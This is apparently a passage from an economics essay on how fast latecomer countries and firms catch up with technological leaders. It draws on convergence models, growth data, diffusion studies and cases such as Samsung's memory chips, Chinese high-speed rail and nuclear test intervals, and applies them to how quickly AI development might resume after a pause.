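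The same list shows that a single success is weak evidence for the form of the equation. South Korea's productivity rose from a quarter of the American level in 1960, where the worked example starts, to 61 percent in 1995. The exponential equation reproduces this with φ at about 0.034, and the logistic one with φ at about 0.07. Both fit the average over the 35 years, so that average can't distinguish them. They differ mainly in the early years, when productivity would have grown at nearly 10 percent a year under the exponential equation and about 5 percent under the logistic one.

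Tanzania started much further back, at 9 percent of the American level, and its productivity grew by only 0.1 percent a year. With South Korea's φ, its growth should have started at about 33 percent a year under the exponential equation and 6.5 percent under the logistic one. The logistic prediction is closer but still far too high, so most of the difference between the two countries has to come from φ or from something outside the model.

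### Verspagen's tipping point

In both equations so far, a latecomer's long-run position depends on its absorptive capacity and not on where it starts. The economist Bart Verspagen proposed a model in 1991 in which the starting distance matters too. Wamae (2006), in *Why Technological Spillovers elude Developing Countries*, restates it. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' stocks of knowledge, G = ln(T/A) in the notation used here, and growth from borrowing is

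S = αGe^(−G/δ)

The first part, αG, is what the latecomer could learn, and it grows with the gap. The second part is the fraction it does learn, which shrinks as the gap grows. δ is the country's learning capability, which depends on things like education and infrastructure. Borrowing is slow when the gap is small, because there is little to learn, and when the gap is very large, because the latecomer can use hardly any of what is available. It is fastest when G equals δ.

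Suppose α is 0.08, δ is 1, and the frontier's own growth is 2 percentage points faster than the latecomer's. Borrowing then peaks at 2.9 percent a year, when the latecomer is at 37 percent of the frontier. It equals 2 percent, just enough to keep the gap constant, at 70 percent and 12 percent of the frontier, but only the first position is stable. A country that slips a little below 70 percent borrows more and recovers, while one that slips below 12 percent borrows less and less as it falls further behind. Two countries with identical schools and infrastructure can therefore diverge because of where they started. One that starts at 15 percent rises toward 70 percent, while one that starts at 10 percent keeps falling behind.

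Higher learning capability moves the tipping point further from the frontier, so a country can recover from a larger gap. Lower capability can make catch-up impossible. With δ at 0.6, borrowing peaks at less than 1.8 percent, and the country falls behind from any starting point.

In *Barriers to knowledge spillovers and regional convergence in an evolutionary model*, Caniëls and Verspagen (2001) changed the formula but kept the hump and the tipping point. In their version, knowledge also flows from the backward region to the leader, and it travels less easily over long distances. A backward region with a high learning capability can overtake a leader whose research effort is only slightly greater. They also report that Verspagen estimated a simpler version for a large sample of countries after the Second World War and found that falling behind was common.

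Learning capability may depend on the gap. Wamae measures it by the share of the population with technical skills and assumes that skilled people are more likely to emigrate when the gap is large. A country far behind would then lose the people it needs to catch up.

### Does a larger gap mean a faster start?

The three models imply very different growth rates for a latecomer that is far behind. The table shows annual growth from borrowing alone, with the parameter values above.

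| Latecomer's share of frontier | Exponential | Logistic | Verspagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 45% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 15% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In the exponential model, a larger gap always means much faster initial growth. A larger gap also means faster initial growth in the logistic model, but once a latecomer's technology is below a quarter of the frontier level, widening the gap hardly changes the rate. Benhabib and Spiegel describe logistic catch-up as fastest at intermediate distances, which is true of the absolute gain in technology but not of the percentage growth rate. Of these models, only Verspagen's has a growth rate that falls when the gap becomes very large.

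Growth since 1950 looks least like the exponential column. Verspagen and Kaltenberg (2015), in *Catching-Up in a Globalised Context*, tracked income per head at different points of the world distribution. Between 1950 and 2008, income grew 3 percent a year at the 80th percentile, 2.1 percent at the 40th and 1 percent at the 20th. Between 2000 and 2008, the pattern resembled Verspagen's hump. Growth was fastest in the middle, at 3.6 percent a year at the 40th and 60th percentiles, compared with 3 percent at the 80th and 0.8 percent at the 20th.

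The poorest countries tend to have both the widest technology gaps and the least schooling, so their slow growth does not prove that distance holds them back. Even Nelson and Phelps' equation can fit it if φ is small enough. To separate the effect of distance from that of absorptive capacity, we would need countries with similar capacity and very different gaps, and these are rare. Economists still build models in which distance itself is the obstacle. In *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025), a follower whose capital is too far below the frontier's cannot absorb foreign technology, and its income diverges.

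The models' predictions differ much less when the gap is small. Close to the frontier, each formula reduces to a constant times the proportional gap, so halving the gap roughly halves the growth from borrowed technology. Any faster growth has to come from a country's own innovation, which is why Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti later modelled how the best policies change as a country approaches the frontier.

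After a short pause, the gap between current practice and available know-how would be small, and all three models imply that progress would be fastest right after the restart and then slow down. A longer pause would make the restart faster, without limit in the exponential model and up to a ceiling in the logistic one. In Verspagen's model, a long enough pause could make the restart slower, because developers would have fallen too far behind the know-how they were trying to use.

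## How fast have whole economies caught up?

Income per head at the frontier normally grows about 2 percent a year. Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, report that income per head in the early industrialisers has doubled about every 35 years since 1900, which equals 2 percent a year. The United States has been the leader since 1890, and its growth has been unusually steady. Pritchett (1997) fitted a simple trend to American income per head between 1870 and 1929 and extended it to 1994, and the prediction was off by only 10 percent. We can therefore calculate a latecomer's speed ratio by dividing its annual percentage growth in income per head by two.

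### Years to double

The leading economies grew more slowly before 1900. England took nearly a century to double its 1750 income, so a country that industrialises now can easily grow faster than the first industrialisers did without gaining on today's leaders.

Parente and Prescott compared how quickly countries passed through the same range of income at different dates. They took 56 countries that had reached a tenth of the 1985 American income per head by 1965, and counted the years each one needed to get from a tenth to a fifth. The median was 45 years for countries that reached a tenth before 1950 and 15 years for those that reached it after 1950. The later group grew by about 4.7 percent a year, about three times as fast as the earlier group's 1.6 percent.

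All but four of the 56 countries had doubled their income by 1992, and the four exceptions had all suffered long armed insurgencies. But the sample includes only countries that had reached a tenth of the American income level by 1965. India, China and most of Africa were still poorer than that, so the medians cover only countries that had already begun to develop.

Doubling times for single countries go back further:

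| Country and period | Years to double output per head | Growth per year | Ratio to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1780–1838 | 58 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| United States, 1839–1886 | 47 | 1.5% | 0.7 |
| Japan, 1885–1919 | 34 | 2.1% | 1.0 |
| Turkey, 1957–1977 | 20 | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| Brazil, 1961–1979 | 18 | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| South Korea, 1966–1977 | 11 | 6.5% | 3.3 |
| China, 1977–1987 | 10 | 7.2% | 3.6 |

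The last column is a true speed ratio only for the four post-war cases, because the frontier's rate was below 2 percent in the earlier periods. These are also periods of strong growth, picked with hindsight. Brazil's income per head hardly grew in the decade after 1979, and according to Parente and Prescott, Latin America stayed at roughly a quarter of the leader's income for a century.

### Does a later start mean faster growth?

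The economist Robert Lucas turned the falling doubling times into a simple model in 2000. All countries have the same low income in 1800, when one of them starts to grow at 2 percent a year. The others stagnate until they start too, at different dates. From then on, a country's growth rate is

g + β ln(Y/y)

where g is the leader's growth rate, Y is the leader's income, y is the country's own, and β (beta) sets how strongly the gap speeds it up. A country that starts later faces a leader who is further ahead, so it begins faster. With g at 2 percent and β at 0.025, a country that starts in 1850 begins at 4.5 percent a year, one that starts in 1900 at 7 percent, and one that starts in 1950 at 9.5 percent. The 1950 starter then follows this path:

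| Year | Share of leader's income | Growth per year | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5% | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| 1960 | 10% | 7.8% | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 16% | 6.5% | 3.3 |
| 1980 | 24% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 2000 | 42% | 4.1% | 2.1 |
| 2050 | 78% | 2.6% | 1.3 |

Because the bonus depends on the logarithm of the gap, the model avoids the implausibly high growth rates that Nelson and Phelps' equation gives for very poor countries. A country at 1 percent of the leader's income would start out growing at 13.5 percent a year instead of nearly 500 percent.

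Lucas's model is too optimistic because it assumes that every country that starts growing goes on to close the gap. It predicts that a country that started in 1900 would have reached about 85 percent of the leader's income by 2000, but Latin America, which started around then, was still near 25 percent. In a later version, Lucas limited the argument to economies that Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner's classification counted as open. He argued that knowledge flows to these economies follow simple and stable laws. This makes the model more plausible, but the speed of catch-up then depends on a country's policies as well as its starting date.

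In Parente and Prescott's own model, countries that start later grow faster at first, but a late start does not by itself let them catch up. All countries can draw on the same world knowledge, but some use it less efficiently because their governments protect firms and workers who would lose from new methods. A country that starts in 1900 doubles its income in its first 50 years, while the country that started in 1700 gained only a fifth over the same length of time. If the later starter's relative efficiency never improves, its income eventually settles at 16 percent of the leader's. To catch up, it must remove the constraints on its producers.

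Lifting an AI ban is more like that kind of reform than like a late start, because it removes a constraint when the knowledge already exists. To estimate how fast a country should respond, Parente and Prescott simulated Japan's income after raising its efficiency to the American level all at once in 1957. With a capital share of 0.40, which covers only physical capital such as buildings and machines, the simulated Japan caught up faster than the real one. To match the real path, they needed a share between 0.55 and 0.65, which implies heavy investment in intangible capital such as training, organisation and research. Catch-up in this model takes years even after a complete and immediate reform, because people have to build up that capital.

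The size of that investment is a weak point. It comes to between 35 and 55 percent of GDP, and national accounts don't record most of it. The figure is possible, since Parente and Prescott estimated from studies of firms and households that it could be as high as 50 percent in the United States. But they chose the capital share to fit Japan's growth, so the fit isn't evidence that intangible capital slowed Japan down.

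### The fastest sustained episodes

Between 1957 and 1969, Japan's income per head rose from 25 to 50 percent of the American level, while American income grew by 40 percent. Japanese income therefore multiplied by 2.8 in twelve years, or about 9 percent a year. That is 4.5 times the frontier's ordinary rate, but only about 3.2 times the American rate in those years, because the United States also grew faster than usual in the 1960s. Parente and Prescott started in 1957 because Japan had by then recovered from the war, whereas growth rates that start in 1950 include some of the recovery.

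The next table covers longer periods. South Korea's growth rate comes from World Bank figures reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. The other growth rates and all the income shares are approximate and come from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates.

| Country and period | Growth per year | Speed ratio | Share of US income, start → end | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
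| Japan, 1950–1973 | 8% | 4 | a fifth → two-thirds | about 15 |
| South Korea, 1965–1990 | 7.1% | 3.6 | a tenth → over a third | about 20 |
| Taiwan, 1950–1990 | 6% | 3 | a tenth → two-fifths | about 30 |
| China, 1978–2008 | 6.6% | 3.3 | a twentieth → a fifth | about 30 |

China's official statistics show growth of more than 8 percent a year over those three decades, which would raise its ratio above 4. Economists disagree about how far to trust these figures, so it is unclear whether China beat Japan's record. In single years, growth per head exceeded 10 percent in all four countries, a ratio above 5, but none of them sustained that for a decade.

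The last column gives the gap in years of ordinary progress, taken as growth of 2 percent a year. By this measure, a country with a fifth of American income is about 81 years behind, and one with two-thirds is about 20 years behind. Japan moved from the first level to the second in 23 years, making up three-quarters of its lag. China was about 150 years behind in 1978 and about 80 years behind in 2008. The fastest latecomers closed the gap much more quickly than it had opened, but still needed about 15 to 30 years to close half of it.

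Parente and Prescott note that no country at the top of the income distribution has quadrupled its income per head in 25 years, which takes growth of about 5.7 percent a year. The leader has always needed at least 80 years to do this. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all started poor, and each doubled its income in a decade or less.

### Baumol's convergence and De Long's sample

Most other poor countries caught up much less, even though, as the economist Dani Rodrik points out, they can sell on world markets, borrow rich countries' savings and adopt their technology.

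The evidence for catch-up once looked stronger. In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, Baumol (1986) used Maddison's figures for 1870 to 1979 and found remarkable convergence among the industrialised market economies. Those with the lowest productivity in 1870 had grown fastest over the following century. Planned economies seemed to have converged too, but he saw no such tendency in less developed countries.

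In a comment also titled *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, De Long (1988) traced much of the result to the choice of countries. Maddison had compiled long data series for countries that were rich by the 1970s, so any country in the data that had been poor in 1870 must have grown quickly.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two countries have an income of 1,000 in 1870 and two have 3,000. Over the next century, income quadruples in one country of each pair and grows twelvefold in the other, so growth is unrelated to starting income. The poor countries finish at 4,000 and 12,000, and the rich ones at 12,000 and 36,000. A historian who studies only countries that finish with at least 12,000 leaves out the poor country whose income quadrupled. The remaining poor country grew twelvefold, while the rich countries grew eightfold on average, so starting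 poor appears to have sped up growth.

De Long instead chose countries that had looked promising in 1870. He dropped Japan, which was poor then, and added countries such as Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Convergence was much weaker in the new sample. Errors in the 1870 estimates weaken the evidence further, because underestimating a country's early income overstates its later growth. Selection by outcome and errors in early income estimates also affect the table of fastest episodes above.

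### The 2 percent rule

Economists such as Robert Barro later tested whether each country approaches its own long-run income level, rather than the leader's. That level depends on things like schooling, investment and institutions. They found that countries do approach their own levels, closing on average about 2 percent of the remaining gap each year. Barro calls this an "iron law". It is known as conditional convergence because it holds only after accounting for differences between countries' long-run levels.

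At that pace, half of a gap closes in about 35 years. A country at half its long-run level grows about 1.4 percentage points faster than it eventually will. If its long-run growth is 2 percent, it starts at 3.4 percent, a speed ratio of 1.7. At a quarter of its long-run level, the ratio is about 2.4.

The long-run level may be low. If a country's schools and institutions would support only 30 percent of the leader's income and it now has 15 percent, it will grow quickly for a few decades and then stop gaining on the leader. A similar country already at 30 percent will not catch up any further under its current policies, even though it is about 60 years behind. This is how the 2 percent rule can hold even though Latin America went a century without converging.

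Manufacturing seemed to be an exception. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, Rodrik (2013) found that output per worker in manufacturing industries in 118 countries converged at 2.9 percent a year, without controlling for differences in policy or institutions. At that rate, an industry with a quarter of the frontier's productivity grows about 4 percentage points faster than the frontier, and half the gap closes in 24 years. Rodrik (2011) compared such industries to an automatic escalator that a country's workers need only step onto. He argued that poor countries as a whole didn't converge because few of their workers were in manufacturing and industrialisation was slow.

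Rodrik's finding matters here because foreign technology should be easiest to copy in factories, but the finding now looks doubtful. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2026) reassessed Rodrik's paper using newer data from the University of Groningen for 68 countries and found no such convergence between 1990 and 2018.

Herrendorf and colleagues blame the surveys behind Rodrik's figures, which leave out many small or unregistered firms. Registered firms in poor countries also employ many workers off the books and probably don't report them. If a factory has 100 workers throughout but reports 80 of them in one year and 60 ten years later, its measured productivity rises by a third even if its output stays the same. Herrendorf and colleagues found that measured productivity grew faster where the surveys' coverage of workers had fallen. When they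 removed the countries with large falls in coverage, the convergence in Rodrik's data disappeared.

The two datasets gave starkly different results even for the same 48 countries between 1995 and 2005, so the disagreement does not come from covering different countries and dates. The Groningen figures include self-employed and informal workers and use separate price comparisons for each sector, so they are the better guide to manufacturing as a whole. Rodrik limited his claim to formal manufacturing. Large modern factories may still catch up quickly, but his data can't establish this if even those factories under-report their workers.

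### Did poor countries start to converge after 1990?

Around 2021, two groups of economists reported that poorer countries had begun to catch up with richer ones. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found that a trend towards convergence began around 1990 and that by the 2000s poorer countries were growing faster than richer ones on average, without adjusting for differences in policy. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian dated the change to the mid-1990s and estimated that poorer countries were closing about 0.7 percent of the gap each year.

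At 0.7 percent a year, a third of Barro's rate, half the gap takes a century to close. A country at a tenth of the frontier would grow 1.6 percentage points faster than the leader, for a speed ratio of 1.8. Kremer and his co-authors attribute the convergence both to faster growth in poorer countries and to slower growth at the frontier.

Patel and his co-authors found that middle-income countries grew faster than both rich and poor ones, which matches the hump that Verspagen and Kaltenberg found for 2000 to 2008. They also found that growth had become steadier, with fewer sudden accelerations and collapses. This suggests that the change was due more to fewer collapses than to more countries growing exceptionally fast.

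Herrendorf and colleagues support the main finding. Output per worker across their 68 countries converged modestly between 1990 and 2018. It converged in farming and in market services such as trade, transport and finance, but not in manufacturing, the only exception. Their data cover mostly the same years as the earlier studies, so the result is more a check on the measurements than a test of whether the trend will last. As of 2026, the finding of modest convergence since the 1990s seems fairly secure. Researchers have not settled which parts of the economy produced it, and the older answer, that manufacturing drives catch-up in poor countries, has lost much of its support.

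### How common were high speed ratios?

Between 1965 and 1990, fast catch-up was concentrated in a few East Asian economies. The table uses figures from *Economic Growth in East Asia*. The table's last column divides each region's growth rate by the 2.4 percent rate of high-income economies over the same period, so a value below 1 means the region fell further behind.

| Region or economy, 1965–1990 | Growth per head, per year | Ratio to 2% | Ratio to high-income economies |
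|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7.1% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Singapore | 6.5% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Hong Kong | 6.2% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Indonesia | 4.5% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Thailand | 4.4% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 4.1% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| South Asia | 1.9% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Latin America | 1.8% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Middle East | 1.8% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Prescott and Parente found in *Changes in the Wealth of Nations* that the gap between the richest and poorest countries changed little in the post-war decades, although individual countries moved a long way up or down.

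Poor countries did better after 1990, but high speed ratios remained rare. Herrendorf and colleagues give growth in output per worker between 1990 and 2018 for 51 mostly poor economies in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Growth was below 2 percent a year in 19 of them (a speed ratio below 1), between 2 and 4 percent in 27 (a ratio between 1 and 2), and above 4 percent in only 5 (a ratio above 2). More than 40 percent of the 51 had started with less than a tenth of American output per worker, so nearly all of them had a gap to close.

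Shorter bursts were much more common. In a 2005 paper, Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik counted growth accelerations. To qualify, a country's growth per head had to rise by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5 percent a year, and stay there for eight years. Its output also had to end above its previous peak, which excluded simple recoveries. They found 83 cases in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992, which implies that a country had about a one in four chance of an acceleration in any given decade. The threshold corresponds to a speed ratio of only 1.75, but many economies that never came close to the frontier sustained it for eight years.

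Higher ratios have usually lasted for less time than the East Asian cases suggest. In 2014 Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that episodes of growth above 6 percent a year, a ratio above 3, had a median length of about nine years. Growth then tended to fall back towards the world average. Taiwan and China, which stayed above 6 percent for around three decades, are extreme exceptions. Japan's ratio was about 4 from 1950 to 1973, but in the 1990s its income per head grew more slowly than America's.

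## How fast have followers caught up in a single technology?

National income depends on thousands of technologies, and also on schools, laws and farms that change slowly, so it may understate how fast a follower can catch up in one field. AI development is closer to a single technology than to an economy. Economists have estimated how long individual technologies took to reach each country, and in a few industries we can follow one latecomer until it caught up.

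### When a technology arrives

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. Records seldom give the year in which a country adopted something, so they inferred it from the shape of the curve of use. After allowing for income and a trend common to all countries, their equation says that the logarithm of use rises with

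b ln(t − T)

where t is the current year, T is the year of arrival and b is a constant for each technology. The slope of this term is b/(t − T), so it is four times as steep ten years after arrival as it is after forty. A country whose merchant fleet is still growing steeply must have adopted steamships fairly recently. By this method, steamships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. An American inventor had patented a steamboat in 1788, so the lag was 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria.

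The method gave plausible and precise estimates for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs. Among these, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 years. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

Part of that fall is an artefact of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years, because any country that took longer to adopt it is missing. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same decline among technologies invented before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less.

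The lags also count from a technology's invention rather than its adoption by the leading country, so they can be long even when no country is behind. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to newer technologies and found an average lag of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The standard deviation across 21 countries was only one year, presumably because adoption in all of them depended on better batteries. In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies explain 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain only 18 percent.

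Slow adopters can become fast ones, though. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often had longer adoption lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later technologies about as quickly as rich countries did. Their incomes took off in the same period, but the estimates do not show whether faster adoption caused the growth or the growth paid for the adoption.

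### How widely it is then used

Two countries can get their first telephones in the same year and end up with very different numbers of them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) therefore estimated arrival and intensity of use separately, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, while low intensity moves it down. The table shows six of the technologies. Its last column gives use in the average country as a share of use in Western countries, after adjusting for income.

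| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Relative use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag was 42 years and the average intensity was 47 percent of the Western level. The intensity figure includes the Western countries themselves, so the average for the rest of the world must have been lower.

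Adoption lags fell faster outside the West than in it, so poorer countries began to get new technologies closer to when Western countries did. But the gap in how much they used each technology widened by about 0.5 percent for each year later that it was invented, which makes relative use about 40 percent lower for a technology that is a century newer. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

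Mobile networks may be an exception to the pattern. Fink and colleagues found that fourth-generation (4G) networks arrived after two years on average, and that developing economies used them at 135 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. They call this leapfrogging. However, the 135 percent figure is based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it, so it is closer to a measure of arrival than of use. Their figures for relative use are only 44 percent for the internet and 50 percent for personal computers.

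Once a technology has arrived, lagging countries gain on the leaders in using it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4 percent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. That is twice the rate at which Barro found incomes converge. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The gap in use can still widen across successive technologies, because each new one can open a gap before countries have closed the last.

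### South Korea's entry into memory chips

Averages over many countries reveal little about how fast a determined follower can move. The best-documented example of such a follower is Samsung, which entered the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. A 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits and a 1M chip about a million. According to *Jump to becoming*, an account by the Korean state research institute ETRI, a new generation with four times the capacity appeared every three years and sold for only five or six years. A firm four years late had a year or two left to earn back its investment.

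South Korea began in the 1960s by assembling chips for American companies, which supplied all the equipment and materials. Returning engineers brought home some know-how. According to SemiWiki, a Korean engineer named Kang, formerly of Motorola, co-founded a chip company in California in 1973. Samsung acquired its Korean successor, Korea Semiconductor, in 1974. When Samsung decided in 1983 to make memory chips in earnest, it licensed a 64K design from the American firm Micron and bought a manufacturing process from Sharp of Japan. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it hired Korean engineers who had worked at American chip makers.

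| Generation | Samsung's date | Time behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | about 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 or 1985 | 2 to 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | 1991 | none; first to mass-produce it |
| 256M | 1994 | ahead of Japan |

Several of these gaps come from two weak sources, an unsigned blog post called *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) and an anonymous web book, *FAB / VOL. II*, which give conflicting accounts of the 256K chip. The later dates are better supported. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) reports that Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest producer of all memory chips in 1993. South Korea passed Japan in 1999.

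Between the end of 1983 and the middle of 1988, Samsung cut its lag behind the leaders from four years to six months. It covered about eight years of their progress in four and a half, a speed ratio of 1.8. Over the whole period to 1991, the ratio was about 1.5. This is less than half the ratio of the Korean economy between 1965 and 1990, even though the capacity of Samsung's chips rose 64-fold in under five years. The leaders were quadrupling capacity every three years, so Samsung would have had to quadruple it every nine months to reach a ratio of 4. A high speed ratio is harder to reach when the frontier moves fast, as it does in AI.

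### Buying a design and learning to make it

Samsung caught up fastest at the start, gaining more years on the leaders in its first year than in the following seven. According to Asia Economy's *[Chip Talk] Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, the 64K chip reduced the gap from ten years to four. Samsung produced it about ten months after announcing its plans, and built the factory in six months when two or three years was normal. It then took more than seven years to close the remaining four-year gap. The starting figure of ten years is a newspaper's estimate. Samsung also already had nine years of experience in semiconductors, so the licence doesn't fully explain the early gain.

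A factory that has a chip's design still has to learn how to make the chip cheaply. Profit depends on the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and engineers raise it by finding and removing one fault after another. Shin argues that skill in mass production mattered more than skill in design. His evidence is that the leaders took three years to get from a finished 16M chip to mass production, while Samsung took two. In the 2000s, Toshiba developed new generations of another type of memory before Samsung did, but Samsung mass-produced them first and took the market.

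Samsung also could not buy this skill along with its machines. South Korea still imported 97 percent of its chip-making equipment in 1989. Other companies could order much the same machines from the same suppliers, so the equipment alone cannot explain why Samsung overtook them.

Japanese firms caught up with American ones in memory chips only after they began to work on two generations at once, instead of just copying the current one. In the 1970s, when they had nearly matched the American 1K chip, the Americans brought out the 4K, and when they had nearly matched that, the 16K. The Japanese firms then worked on the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, and they had a 64K chip in 1979, almost as soon as the Americans. Samsung also worked on the 4M and 16M chips at the same time.

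Working on two generations of chips at once is expensive. Japanese chip makers put 17.8 percent of their sales into capital spending between 1973 and 1978, compared with 12 percent for American ones. The management scholar Linsu Kim put the cost of developing the 4M chip in South Korea at about $110 million over three years, not including factories. The government paid more than half, and several companies shared the rest. Samsung also had to keep investing after chip prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, when Korean producers were losing money.

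Followers did much worse in chips other than memory. By 2015, when Shin wrote, Intel had led in microprocessors for more than four decades, and American firms still led in designing chips for specific uses. Asian latecomers took the lead in memory, which needs the least design work of the three and depends most on capital and manufacturing skill.

### High-speed rail in China

Catching up is easier when the frontier moves slowly. Japan opened the first high-speed railway in 1964, with trains running at 210 km/h. In 2007, the fastest French trains ran at 320 km/h, so top speeds had risen by about 1 percent a year. A country that bought a good foreign train was therefore very close to the frontier and would stay close for years.

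In 2004 and 2005, China's railway ministry ordered trains from Alstom, Bombardier, Kawasaki and Siemens on condition that they shared technology with Chinese manufacturers. In August 2008, a line between Beijing and Tianjin opened with a top speed of 350 km/h, the fastest regular service in the world at the time. The line opened 44 years after Japan began high-speed service and four years after China's first contracts with the foreign companies.

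As with Samsung's first chip, those four years mostly measure how long it took to buy the technology, since the trains on the new line were adapted from a Siemens design. The Fuxing, which Chinese engineers designed and whose intellectual property China claims, entered service in 2017, 13 years after the first contracts. China also had a setback in 2011, when it lowered its top speed to 300 km/h and a collision near Wenzhou in July killed 40 people. Trains did not return to 350 km/h until 2017.

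By the end of 2024, China had about 48,000 km of high-speed rail line, more than the rest of the world combined. Japan had built about 3,000 km in 60 years. Per person, China's network is larger than Japan's but less than half the size of Spain's. China therefore caught up with the leaders in how widely it used the technology as well as in acquiring it, which Comin and Mestieri found to be rare. But railways are an unusually favourable case, because a government that wants more of them can pay to have them built.

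### From fission to thermonuclear tests

Unlike Samsung and the Chinese train makers, countries that developed nuclear weapons mostly had no one willing to sell them the technology. But every country after the United States knew that a fission weapon was possible, and from November 1952 they also knew that a thermonuclear weapon was. If not knowing this had been the main obstacle, the later countries should all have moved from fission to thermonuclear weapons faster than the United States did.

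| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

Some of the dates depend on what counts as thermonuclear. A looser definition moves the British test to May 1957 and the Soviet test to August 1953, which cuts the Soviet interval to four years.

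China went from its first fission test to its first thermonuclear test in little more than a third of the time the United States took, a speed ratio of 2.7, while France took longer than the United States. The contrast between China and France is the most informative because both had equally good proof that thermonuclear weapons could be built. The same three countries had already tested them when China and France each first tested a fission weapon. China's first fission test came more than four years after France's, but its first thermonuclear test came 14 months before France's.

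Later nuclear states took even longer to go from a first nuclear test to a claimed thermonuclear test. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998, though many foreign analysts doubt it. North Korea made a similar claim in 2017, eleven years after its first test.

The intervals do not measure effort or skill, because a government may wait years before it wants the second weapon, or start work on it before testing the first, much as Samsung developed two generations of chip together. Even so, the intervals range from under three years to more than eight, so knowing that the second weapon was feasible did not determine the pace. After a worldwide AI pause, developers would not even know whether the next generation of models was feasible.

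### What the fast cases shared

Samsung and the Chinese train makers could learn from foreign firms that competed for their business, much as some AI followers can now start from models that rivals have published. They also had relevant experience, since Samsung's parent group had mass-produced consumer electronics and Chinese factories had built ordinary trains for decades. In both cases, the backers focused on a narrow goal and kept investing through a long period without returns. China's weapons programme was also focused and state-funded, but it had no open market to buy from.

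We know about these cases because they succeeded, so we cannot infer from their speed ratios how fast a typical follower moves. Many developing countries assembled chips for foreign companies, as South Korea did in the 1960s, but most never made a competitive chip of their own. To estimate the odds of catching up, we would need a list of every firm and government that seriously tried, including those that gave up early and left few records.

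Money and experience did not guarantee success even in memory chips. NEC and Hitachi, two of the Japanese companies that had overtaken the Americans around 1980, merged their DRAM businesses in 2000 to form Elpida, which later absorbed Mitsubishi's DRAM business. In 2013 Micron, the American firm that had licensed its 64K design to Samsung, bought what was left of Elpida.

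## Why do some latecomers stall or never start?

Most latecomers start with far less money and experience than Japan's chip makers had. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) gave an influential account of why being far behind the leader helps some latecomers and not others.

He began with the age of machinery. Suppose frontier technology improves by 2 percent a year. When a leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine, the new one is about 49 percent more productive. A backward country that replaces a machine of the same age can gain much more, because its old machine was already out of date when it was installed. If the design was 30 years old at that point, the replacement brings 50 years of progress at once, a gain of about 169 percent.

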